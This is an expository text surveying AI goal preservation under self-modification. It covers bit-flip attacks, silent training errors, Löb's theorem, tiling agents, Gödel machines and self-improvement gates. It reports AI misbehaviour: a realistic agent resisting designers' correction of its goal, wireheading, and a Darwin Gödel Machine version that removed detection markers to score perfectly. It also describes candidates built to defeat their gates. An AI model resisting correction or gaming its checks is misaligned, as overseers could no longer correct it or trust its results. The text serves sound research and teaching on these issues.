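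Their own tool tries to prove that no such flip exists. Its fault model lets an attacker change one parameter by flipping up to one, two or four of its bits. The specification requires the network to give the right answer for every input in a region, whichever parameter the attacker chooses. For an eight-bit version of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, four flips allow about two million altered networks. The tool replaces a parameter with a range that includes every value the flips could produce, so it doesn't have to check these networks one at a time. It then uses bound propagation to compute bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range, and it passes any parameters that remain in doubt to an exact but slower solver.

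Zhang and colleagues asked only about properties that the intact networks already had. The table gives some of their results, with a time limit of one hour per question.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small digit classifiers | 8,000–52,000 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit classifier, three hidden layers | 110,000 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
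| Digit classifier, five hidden layers | 130,000 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The questions about the small classifiers were the easiest, with a single flipped bit and one exact image, yet more than half of the answers were bad news. The two larger classifiers did much better on harder questions, perhaps because more units share the work. The ACAS Xu networks, which have the most serious job, did worst. (Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions, because their method could prove few properties of the originals even without flips.)

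The tool refuted the claim of resilience in four cases out of five, but a single vulnerable parameter is enough to refute it. For each ACAS Xu property, the tool proved that at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average. Engineers could therefore keep the few vulnerable parameters in better-protected memory and rely on the proof for the rest.

That proof would still cover only one altered parameter. Allowing two would increase the number of possible altered networks in the ACAS Xu case from about two million to about two trillion. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calls bit-flip attacks a critical threat to large language models, which have billions of parameters, compared with thousands in these classifiers.

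### Silent errors in training

Hardware errors also occur without an attack. In *silent data corruption*, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. This is rare on any one chip, but a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and each step builds on the one before.

The best recent measurement comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million monitored GPU-hours of language-model training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google's Gemini team estimated one event every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and Meta's published failure rates for a run on 16,000 GPUs imply about one every eight days. These figures cover only errors that people noticed.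 *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that they understate the damage, because some faults distort a model's parameters without visible signs.

Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰. The faulty GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The wrong sign and the infinity are the same errors as in the 1.0 example, but they occurred in a real training system.

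In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Error-correcting memory didn't help, because the errors arose in the GPUs' calculations. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. When they reran the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts.

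A cheap mathematical check exists for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. If C = AB, adding up each row of C must give the same numbers as multiplying A by the row sums of B. For example,

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, which are also the row sums of C. If a fault turns the 22 into −22, the first row of C adds up to −3 instead of 41, and the check detects the error. In exact arithmetic, the check catches every error confined to a single entry, with a fraction of the computation needed to repeat the multiplication. But training uses numbers with so few digits that ordinary rounding also makes the sums disagree. Engineers therefore have to tolerate small differences, so the check is no longer guaranteed to catch errors within that tolerance. Lei and colleagues adapted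 the check to use the extra precision inside modern GPUs. Their system repeats any suspicious calculation while the chips would otherwise be idle, and as a whole it slows training by less than 1%.

Hardware errors that escape detection can have lasting effects. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma and colleagues trained models on machines with real defects. The *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, stayed close to normal while the models' parameters drifted away from those of a healthy run. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the hardware worked. The drift doesn't necessarily make a model worse, since healthy runs with different random choices also end up with different parameters.

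Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they injected errors into two models with about 130 million parameters each. Errors in most calculations made the loss jump and then fall back. Errors in the part that determines which words a model attends to barely moved the loss at first, but did the most damage by the end. Xia and colleagues therefore run that part twice and compare the results. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead watch for suspicious updates and repeat the latest training step when they see one. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

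Both remedies rely on the second attempt coming out differently from a faulty first one. Xia and colleagues state this assumption in their fault model, which covers only transient errors. However, every fault that Lei and colleagues detected was a permanent defect that recurred on the same GPU. Most such defects are intermittent enough that a second attempt exposes them, but a GPU that makes the same mistake every time will go undetected. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by running the same work on two separate groups of GPUs and requiring the results to match bit for bit.

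## Preserving the goal by proof, and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

Error-correcting codes can stop a stray particle from reversing an agent's goal function, but they don't stop the agent from rewriting the function, for example by accidentally dropping a term when it shortens its code. To rule this out, we would have to prove that every successor keeps the goal function, whatever that function is.

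Goertzel calls a system with this property *steadfast*, which he defines informally in *Chinese Parent Theorem* as continuing to pursue the same goals over a long period. He separates the problem of building a reliably beneficial AI into giving the system the right goal and making it steadfast. A steadfast system would preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one.

A chain of successors has no fixed end, so the proof has to use induction, as the thermostat proof did. Suppose the original agent ranks outcomes by a function U and approves only successors that do the same. The second generation then has the right goal, but it may approve a third generation that doesn't. The property therefore has to include its own preservation. Goertzel quotes an informal version from Yudkowsky, in which an AI tries to maximize its goal function and will "provably preserve this entire property (including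 this clause) as it self-modifies". The clause in brackets makes the induction work, but it also makes the proof much harder, because each agent now has to reason about another agent that reasons in the same way.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

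1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher contains axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future.
2. The searcher systematically runs programs that output proofs. It is looking for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is useful.
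3. To count as useful, a rewrite must lead to higher expected utility if the machine makes it now than if the machine keeps its present code and goes on searching.
4. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The comparison in the third step is demanding. Suppose the machine expects a utility of 100 from its present code and 110 from a certain rewrite. To justify the rewrite, it has to prove that 110 is more than it can expect from continuing to search, since further search might turn up another rewrite worth 150. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem relies on this comparison. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), it ensures that the machine never gets stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

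The same paper claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, "then humans will not find one either". This is true only of rewrites that come with proofs. Programmers often adopt a better algorithm because it did well in experiments, and a Gödel machine would have to pass up many such improvements.

The machine preserves its goal indirectly, by judging every rewrite by its present goal function. Reversing that function would usually score very badly, so true axioms would not yield a proof that the reversal is useful. But the successor need not contain the goal function. According to a short history of AI, *2006* (2007), a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. If the machine's only remaining task were to keep a door locked, its best successor might be a single line of code that does this without representing the goal.

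Nobody has built a Gödel machine in this form, and Goertzel called it "an obviously infeasible architecture". The search alone would take far too long. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and proofs about real software can be far longer than that. The seL4 proofs run to more than a million lines. Schmidhuber proves that the search is asymptotically efficient, but this still allows an enormous constant slowdown. He argues that the machine could reduce this slowdown by rewriting itself, "provided the utility of such speed-ups is provable at all".

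The axioms are another difficulty. They must describe the environment well enough for the machine to derive how much utility each rewrite will bring, and also how much it could expect from further search. If they are too weak, the searcher never finds a proof and the machine runs its initial solver forever, which is harmless but no improvement. (The later Darwin Gödel Machine gives up the proofs and tests its rewrites instead.)

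### Löb's theorem

An agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs, even with unlimited computing power and perfect axioms. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". A proof is a finite string of symbols, which we can code as a number, so □P is itself a statement about numbers and T can be used to reason about it. Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts □P → P for every statement P, since this means only that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem is that T itself yields this implication only where it is redundant:

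If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also limited what fixed axioms could prove about the program that searches for contradictions.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence, much as the halting proof used a program that runs on its own text. For any P, we can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P". We also need three facts about T. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. T proves a general version of this, □L → □□L. And T proves that if it proves both A → B and A, then it proves B. The argument then runs as follows:

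1. T proves L → (□L → P), because of how we constructed L.
2. T also proves that it proves line 1, and so it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. Since T proves □L → □□L, line 2 gives □L → □P.
4. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Together with line 3, this gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give P.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

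In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that models agents that should be willing to build agents very like themselves. The simplest such agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. This agent might consider building a successor with the same goal, rule and axioms. G(b) stands for the statement "if the successor takes action b, the goal is achieved".

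1. The parent may build the successor only if it can prove that this will achieve the goal. To do so, it has to show that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
2. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor takes an action b only if T proves G(b).
3. To get from "T proves G(b)" to G(b) itself, the parent needs □G(b) → G(b).
4. It needs this for every action open to the successor, because it doesn't know which one the successor will choose.
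5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □G(b) → G(b) only if T already proves G(b).
6. Some of the possible actions are harmful. For these G(b) is false, so T does not prove it unless T is unsound. The parent therefore cannot complete its argument, and it refuses to build the successor.

The parent can't avoid this obstacle by proving that the successor will never choose a harmful action b. It would have to prove that T does not prove G(b). Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so such a proof would also show that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

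This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*, and it differs from the limits set by undecidability. A sound gatekeeper must reject some safe programs, but engineers can work around this by writing programs that are easy to verify. Here the agent rejects an exact copy of itself, which should be the easiest successor to approve. An engineer who believes T's axioms can see that the copy is as safe as the original. The agent can't follow the same reasoning, because T can't prove that everything it proves is true.

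We can't simply add that belief to T as a new axiom. If a theory contained □P → P for every P, where □P means that the same theory proves P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every P, including the claim that a harmful action achieves the goal. Unlimited self-trust can also lead to endless delay. Suppose somebody has to press a button on any one day, and each day's agent may leave the job to the next day's agent if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and leaves the job to tomorrow's agent. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

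### Ways round the obstacle

If the successor's search for proofs has a time limit, the parent could run the whole search itself and check the action the successor would choose. This avoids the obstacle but defeats the purpose of building a better successor, because the parent would already have done all the successor's thinking. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, includes the problem of doing without such predictions and calls it *Vingean reflection*. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee in detail what minds smarter than their own will do. Someone who could predict a chess program's every move would play as well as the program does, yet a weak player can have good reason to expect the program to win. Similarly, a parent should be able to approve a successor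 because of how it chooses its actions, without knowing what they will be. In the numbered argument above, this requires proving something about every action the successor might take, and that step needs the missing implication.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ make the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But the hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that reasons as well as it does. Starting with an infinite index only postpones the problem, because the first successor must have a smaller index and every descending sequence of such indices is finite.

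Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even though the rewrites are supposed to improve the AI. T₁₀₀ proves that T₉₉ is consistent, but T₉₉ does not, so a successor using T₉₉ would have to reject some harmless programs that its parent could approve.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes an endless chain of equally strong theories, each asserting that the next is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Without restrictions this fails, because raising every index by one turns a proof in the first theory into a proof in the second, so the first theory would in effect assert its own soundness. To prevent this, theory number n asserts only that if proof number n, in a list of all possible proofs, does not derive a contradiction from the standard axioms of set theory, then the next theory is sound. If set theory is consistent, so is the chain. A calculation can then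 confirm each condition separately, but none of the theories can prove that all the conditions hold. However, every theory in the chain proves that set theory *is* contradictory, since otherwise the theory could prove its own consistency. An AI built on this chain would have a false belief about the foundations of mathematics.

*Parametric polymorphism*, an idea of Benya Fallenstein's, avoids both the countdown and the false belief. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified, and this rule:

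If κ > 0 and the theory proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.

Under the new rule, whatever the theory proves for κ holds for κ − 1, provided κ is greater than 0. The theory is consistent if T's own axioms are true, as induction on κ shows. When κ is 0, the new rule never applies, so the whole theory is true. If the whole theory is true when κ is some number n, then everything it proves is true for n, which makes the rule true for n + 1. The theory is therefore true for every whole number κ, and so it is consistent.

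Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that its action will cause no harm in the next κ steps. It considers spending one step building a successor with the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the agent first checks that the building step is harmless. It knows that the successor will act only after proving that its own action causes no harm for κ steps. From this, the rule lets the agent conclude that there will be no harm for κ − 1 steps after the building step. Adding the building step gives κ steps, which is what the agent had to prove. So it approves the successor, which can approve its own successor by the same argument. Since κ could be any number, we can conclude from outside that the chain causes no harm after any finite number of steps.

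This works for prohibitions, because any violation happens after some finite number of steps. It doesn't let an agent rely on its successors to achieve something eventually, because the agent can't prove that κ is above 0. That is an advantage in the button example, since today's agent has to press the button itself, but many worthwhile plans leave the last step to a later agent. κ also corresponds to nothing in the world, so it is hard to say what it would mean to a real AI. The construction shows that the obstacle is not absolute, but a machine would not plausibly hold the beliefs it requires.

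### Payor's small tiling result

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the difficulty to a toy problem. Someone asks a program whether it would like some chocolate, or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The aim is to write a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a wide range of successors, while ensuring that no chain of successors leads to one that refuses the chocolate.

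James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, begins with the obvious solution. He calls a program, or "bot", *good* if it takes the chocolate and so does every bot in every chain of successors that starts with it. His first bot takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would need a proof that every bot it accepts is good:

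□good(Y) → good(Y), for every Y.

One possible Y is a bot that refuses chocolate, for which good(Y) is false. The line then means that T proves no such falsehood. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove this unless T is inconsistent, so the bot rejects its own copy.

Payor's remedy is to change the definition. A bot is good′ if it takes the chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is good′. His second bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good′. To accept its own copy, it now needs only this:

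□good′(Y) → □good′(Y), for every Y.

This is true of any statement, so T proves it easily and the bot accepts its copy. The second bot also accepts the first bot and every successor the first bot would have accepted.

The new bot proves only that each successor will come with a proof of good′, whereas the first bot tried to prove that all of its successors would take the chocolate. To reach that stronger conclusion, we have to assume that T's proofs are correct and apply the assumption to each bot in the chain in turn. So the bot no longer has to trust T, but the people who run it do. That seems reasonable, because they have to trust T anyway, as part of the trusted base.

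Weakening the definition a little further would make it useless. Suppose a bot counted an action as acceptable if the action was safe *or* T proved it acceptable. T would then prove that any action it proves acceptable is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every action acceptable, including harmful ones. Payor's definition avoids this because it requires every bot in the chain to take the chocolate, whatever else T proves about that bot.

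Payor describes the idea as at least 13 years old and the solution as brittle, though he thinks it would adapt to the standard versions of the problem. He also gives an example of a bot that the solution wrongly rejects. This bot accepts a successor when T proves that T *proves* the successor good′. Anyone who trusts T can see that the extra layer is harmless, but the second bot can't remove it without trusting T. An AI whose successors found new ways of organizing their proofs might often run into such cases.

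In the comments on *Working through a small tiling result*, one reader objected that the definition of good′ refers to itself and might have infinitely many solutions, so a bot would trust its exact copies but not bots that used another solution. The reader soon withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent. Another reader suggested accepting a small risk in each generation, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. If the first successor had a 0.5% chance of going wrong and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total risk would stay below 1%. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need probabilities, but asked why anyone should trust the distribution that supplied them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up the probabilistic approach, to which the Löbian obstacle does not apply.

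### A checker that nothing may rewrite

Many engineers would ask why the agent has to approve changes to its own safeguards. They could put a proof checker in read-only memory, let the agent rewrite everything else, and have the checker block any action that lacks a valid proof. They would need to verify the checker only once. The successors' design would not matter, nor would whether they trusted T, since none of them could act without passing the same check.

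Goertzel's design in *Chinese Parent Theorem* is broadly similar, but it relies on estimates of success instead of proofs. An evaluator outside the system scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. A fixed program uses those scores to choose the system's operating program and the programs that make predictions and search for improvements. A fixed tester checks the predictions against past data. The system may replace any of the chosen programs, but its goal includes keeping the overall arrangement.

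Goertzel conjectured that this design is provably steadfast if the evaluator works as intended and nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof but did not publish one. When a reader objected that the first thing to prove is that the system won't "wirehead", meaning tamper with its own measure of success, he replied that this would follow from a proof that the fixed parts never change. He expected a formally defined goal to be fairly easy to preserve under such restrictions. He thought the hard part was building an evaluator that can adapt the goal to a changing world without losing its spirit.

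The objection to the fixed-checker proposal is that it forbids more than it seems to, most obviously any improvement the agent could make to the checker. If the environment model behind the proofs leaves out a sunny window, the agent may discover the mistake and still be unable to correct it. Letting people replace the checker would help, but the safety of the whole chain would then depend on their judgement, without a proof.

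A more serious problem is that an agent can create a successor without touching its own code. It might write a program for another computer or build a second robot, and neither would have to pass through the original checker. The checker can block the agent from starting such a program, but it can approve the program only if the agent proves that it will behave well. If the program also reasons in T, the Löbian obstacle returns. A fixed checker must therefore forbid the agent from delegating work to any machine that reasons as well as the agent does, unless somebody has found a way around the obstacle.

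The obstacle can arise even when an agent doesn't build another agent. Suppose an agent wants to bake a cake and has to buy flour on Monday. Buying flour leads to a cake only if the agent bakes with it on Tuesday. To prove on Monday that the purchase achieves the goal, the agent has to rely on whatever it will prove on Tuesday, so it faces the same problem as a parent judging its own copy. It can avoid this by working out the whole plan on Monday, but that is impractical when the right action on Tuesday depends on events it can't foresee.

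These replies are weak against a checker that enforces simpler rules. If the rule is that the agent may not open a certain file, the checker can judge each request separately, without predicting what the agent will do next. Many useful rewrites are also easy to approve. To replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one, an agent needs to prove only that both return the same list for every input. The agent then knows that its successor will decide exactly as it would have, so the rewrite can't make matters worse, whether or not T is sound. The obstacle matters when a successor is meant to make better decisions than its parent, and the parent must prove in advance that those decisions will serve the goal.

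## Preserving the goal by expected utility and by automatic gates

An agent could decide whether to build a successor by estimating how likely each outcome is, without proving that the successor will achieve its goal. It would build the successor if that raises its *expected utility*, the average of the scores its goal function gives the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent never needs the implication that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. Whether it keeps its goal function depends on how it values a future in which that function has changed.

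### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that acts in the world and can also replace its own goal function at every step. Its example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program enter a command that replaces its goal function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

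Suppose the program plays one game per step and wins 60% of them, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and each later game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the program keeps its goal function, its expected total score is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If it enters the command, it has no reason to choose good moves from the next game on, and might win only 1% of the time. The value of the command depends on which goal function scores the future games and on whether the program predicts that it will play badly.

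| Agent | Goal function that scores the future | Play it expects after the rewrite | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | As good as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Much worse | 6 | 0.69 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 in every game, or 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so it enters the command. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent expects that entering the command would yield 0.6 from the current game and 0.9 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 from later ones, so it does not change its goal function.

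Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original goal function. Switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation the agent thinks possible would lower its expected utility now, so an optimal policy never makes that switch. Any policy it does adopt is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at the next step. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its goal function if it rewrites itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers ties, in which the agent is free to make harmless changes such as speeding up its code.

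This protects the goal function but not the information that the function scores. The chess program could keep its goal and tamper with the board so that it shows wins. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change the agent itself. If the designers discover that the goal was wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction is a loss according to its present goal.

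Real agents also make mistakes, and this makes the guarantee fragile. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent whose expected utility at the start may fall short of the best possible by a small amount ε. If the agent discounts by a factor γ per step, a loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent may therefore accept a rewrite that makes it lose up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹, measured at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit passes 10, the most the agent could ever collect, at step 67, so from then on the guarantee rules out no loss. They also construct agents whose losses come within a factor γ of the limit.

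Other imperfections do much less damage. A perfect optimizer whose goal function is off by at most 0.01 per step loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, however often it rewrites itself. Losses from slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor also do not grow with time. A perfect optimizer keeps pursuing its almost correct goal, but an agent that makes slightly bad choices can rewrite itself into one that makes worse choices.

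These are worst cases for an agent that can make any change at any time without being corrected. The loss is at most ε by the agent's own discounted standard. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may add a discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. The people who live in that future would bear the whole loss.

### Trusting choices that the agent cannot predict

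The realistic agent evaluates a rewrite by working out how the new policy would act in every possible future, so it does all of its successor's thinking in advance, which research on Vingean reflection tries to avoid. The theorem also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to how its program would act in other circumstances.

Without that assumption, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can have good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after the toss will refuse to pay on heads, because paying would then be a pure loss, so it gets nothing on tails. Before the toss, the agent would gain $45 on average by rewriting itself into one that pays.

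Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it saw anything, so it pays the $10 without any rewrite.

If such an agent chooses its whole policy at the start, tiling is easy to prove. For every policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. If rewards depend only on that behaviour, both policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But no powerful agent could decide in advance what it will do in every situation, so the main theorem of Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses each action when the time comes.

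Suppose that on Monday the agent could rewrite itself so that it is certain to take action b on Tuesday. The proof compares this with leaving Tuesday's choice open:

1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it on Monday and then taking b on Tuesday anyway. This assumes that the world rewards only behaviour, and that a rewrite can fix only one later choice and can't force further rewrites.
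2. Pretending and then taking b is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions for Monday and Tuesday, where Monday's action is not a rewrite.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that if, on Tuesday, it takes its part of the best pair, *whatever that turns out to be*.
4. It is certain that Tuesday's part of the best pair is also the action that will look best on its own.
5. It is certain that on Tuesday it will take the action that looks best on its own.

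The agent can therefore do at least as well without the rewrite. It trusts its later self without predicting what that self will choose, as Vingean reflection requires.

The fourth step can fail. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red button and a green one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it 90% likely that its other choice is red, then pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1. An agent that reasons this way at both choices gets $5 instead of $10, and would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

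Demski and colleagues call the assumption behind the third step rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, which raise problems of self-reference that the paper leaves open. In effect, the theorem describes an agent whose estimates already agree with calculations it has yet to do. The paper calls its results mathematical sketches.

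To make the theorem more realistic, they start from *logical induction*, a theory of uncertainty about calculations that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. The usual laws of probability require an agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. By that standard, the probability that the millionth digit of π is 7 must be 0 or 1, though 1/10 is a sensible estimate for anyone who hasn't worked it out. The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose, but finding those bets may take a great deal of calculation. Logical induction requires only that any strategy for exploiting an agent's probabilities be complicated to describe or take a lot of computation.

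Combining this with updateless decision theory has proved difficult. An updateless agent acts on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done any reasoning. The agent must also treat its entire belief state as an observation, but a sentence describing that state is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would yield a better tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

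### A candidate that defeats its gate

Developers can let an agent propose rewrites of itself and leave the decision to a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each one. The gate may be a set of tests, a model trained to predict what people would approve, or another AI system acting as a reviewer.

In practice, a gate has to decide every time whether to accept a change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always decides can accept every improvement and nothing else. They measure a program's quality with a score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement if it raises the score.

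Suppose a gate V always stops and accepts exactly the improvements, so that it is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be a program that does the following:

- It runs V on the proposal to replace p with q.
- If V accepts, q outputs 0.
- If V rejects, q outputs 1.

Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that a program can contain such a reference to itself. Because V always stops, so does q. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete. Therefore, a gate that always stops cannot be both sound and complete.

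Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result about what gates can decide is close to Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, which resembles a trained system learning to exploit its evaluator. They also show that no gate can always do the easier task of finding *some* improvement in any list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator can fill the list with copies of p, except for a version of q at the top that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't, so the gate fails either way.

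Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins, always stops and is wrong with probability at most 1/3, a program can simulate every sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn a lot about a gate by watching what it accepts. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a fixed program.

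As with Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers, developers can give up completeness. A gate that rejects q loses one odd improvement but lets in nothing harmful. The original Gödel machine requires a proof of each improvement, so it is sound in this way if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements.

### What a time limit hides

Limits on computation restore both guarantees, but only for a more modest score. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers at most B proposals. The gate can run the current program and each proposal for T steps and return the first proposal that scores higher. It always stops, never returns a change that fails to raise this score, and finds one that does if there is one among the B proposals. (The gate also limits the time it spends waiting for each proposal.)

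The candidate q is no longer a threat, because the gate takes more than T steps to run. A program that runs the whole gate inside itself can't finish in time, so it scores 0. Moser and colleagues provide machine-checkable Lean versions of this result and the two impossibility theorems.

The guarantee covers each update by the limited score, while people care about what the system can do without the limit. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates in which the two scores move in opposite directions. With six tasks, it looks like this:

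| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. The gate checks only the answers that arrive in time, so it correctly records three improvements in a row while the system loses half its ability. The example involves no deception. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating the system with a larger budget, which would reveal the missing answers. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these tests.

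Current self-modifying systems rely on limited scores of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine, presented by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests each new version on a set of programming problems and keeps an archive of the versions that work. It selects the parents of later versions from this archive, favouring those with high scores. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, selects parents by their descendants' scores, which also come from benchmarks.

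One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows the weakness. They tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it hadn't used, and scored each version with a program that looked for certain markers in its records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so unlike q, it didn't have to predict the gate's verdict.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, a preprint from October 2025, describes a different loss, in which an agent that can enlarge its own model may fit its data better after every change yet become worse at learning from them. For example, a polynomial with 100 adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through 100 measurements that are pure noise, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it can predict the next measurement. The preprint argues that an agent keeps its general guarantees of learning if and only if the complexity of every model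 it can reach stays within a fixed limit. It therefore recommends a gate that checks complexity as well as performance.

### Small risks over many updates

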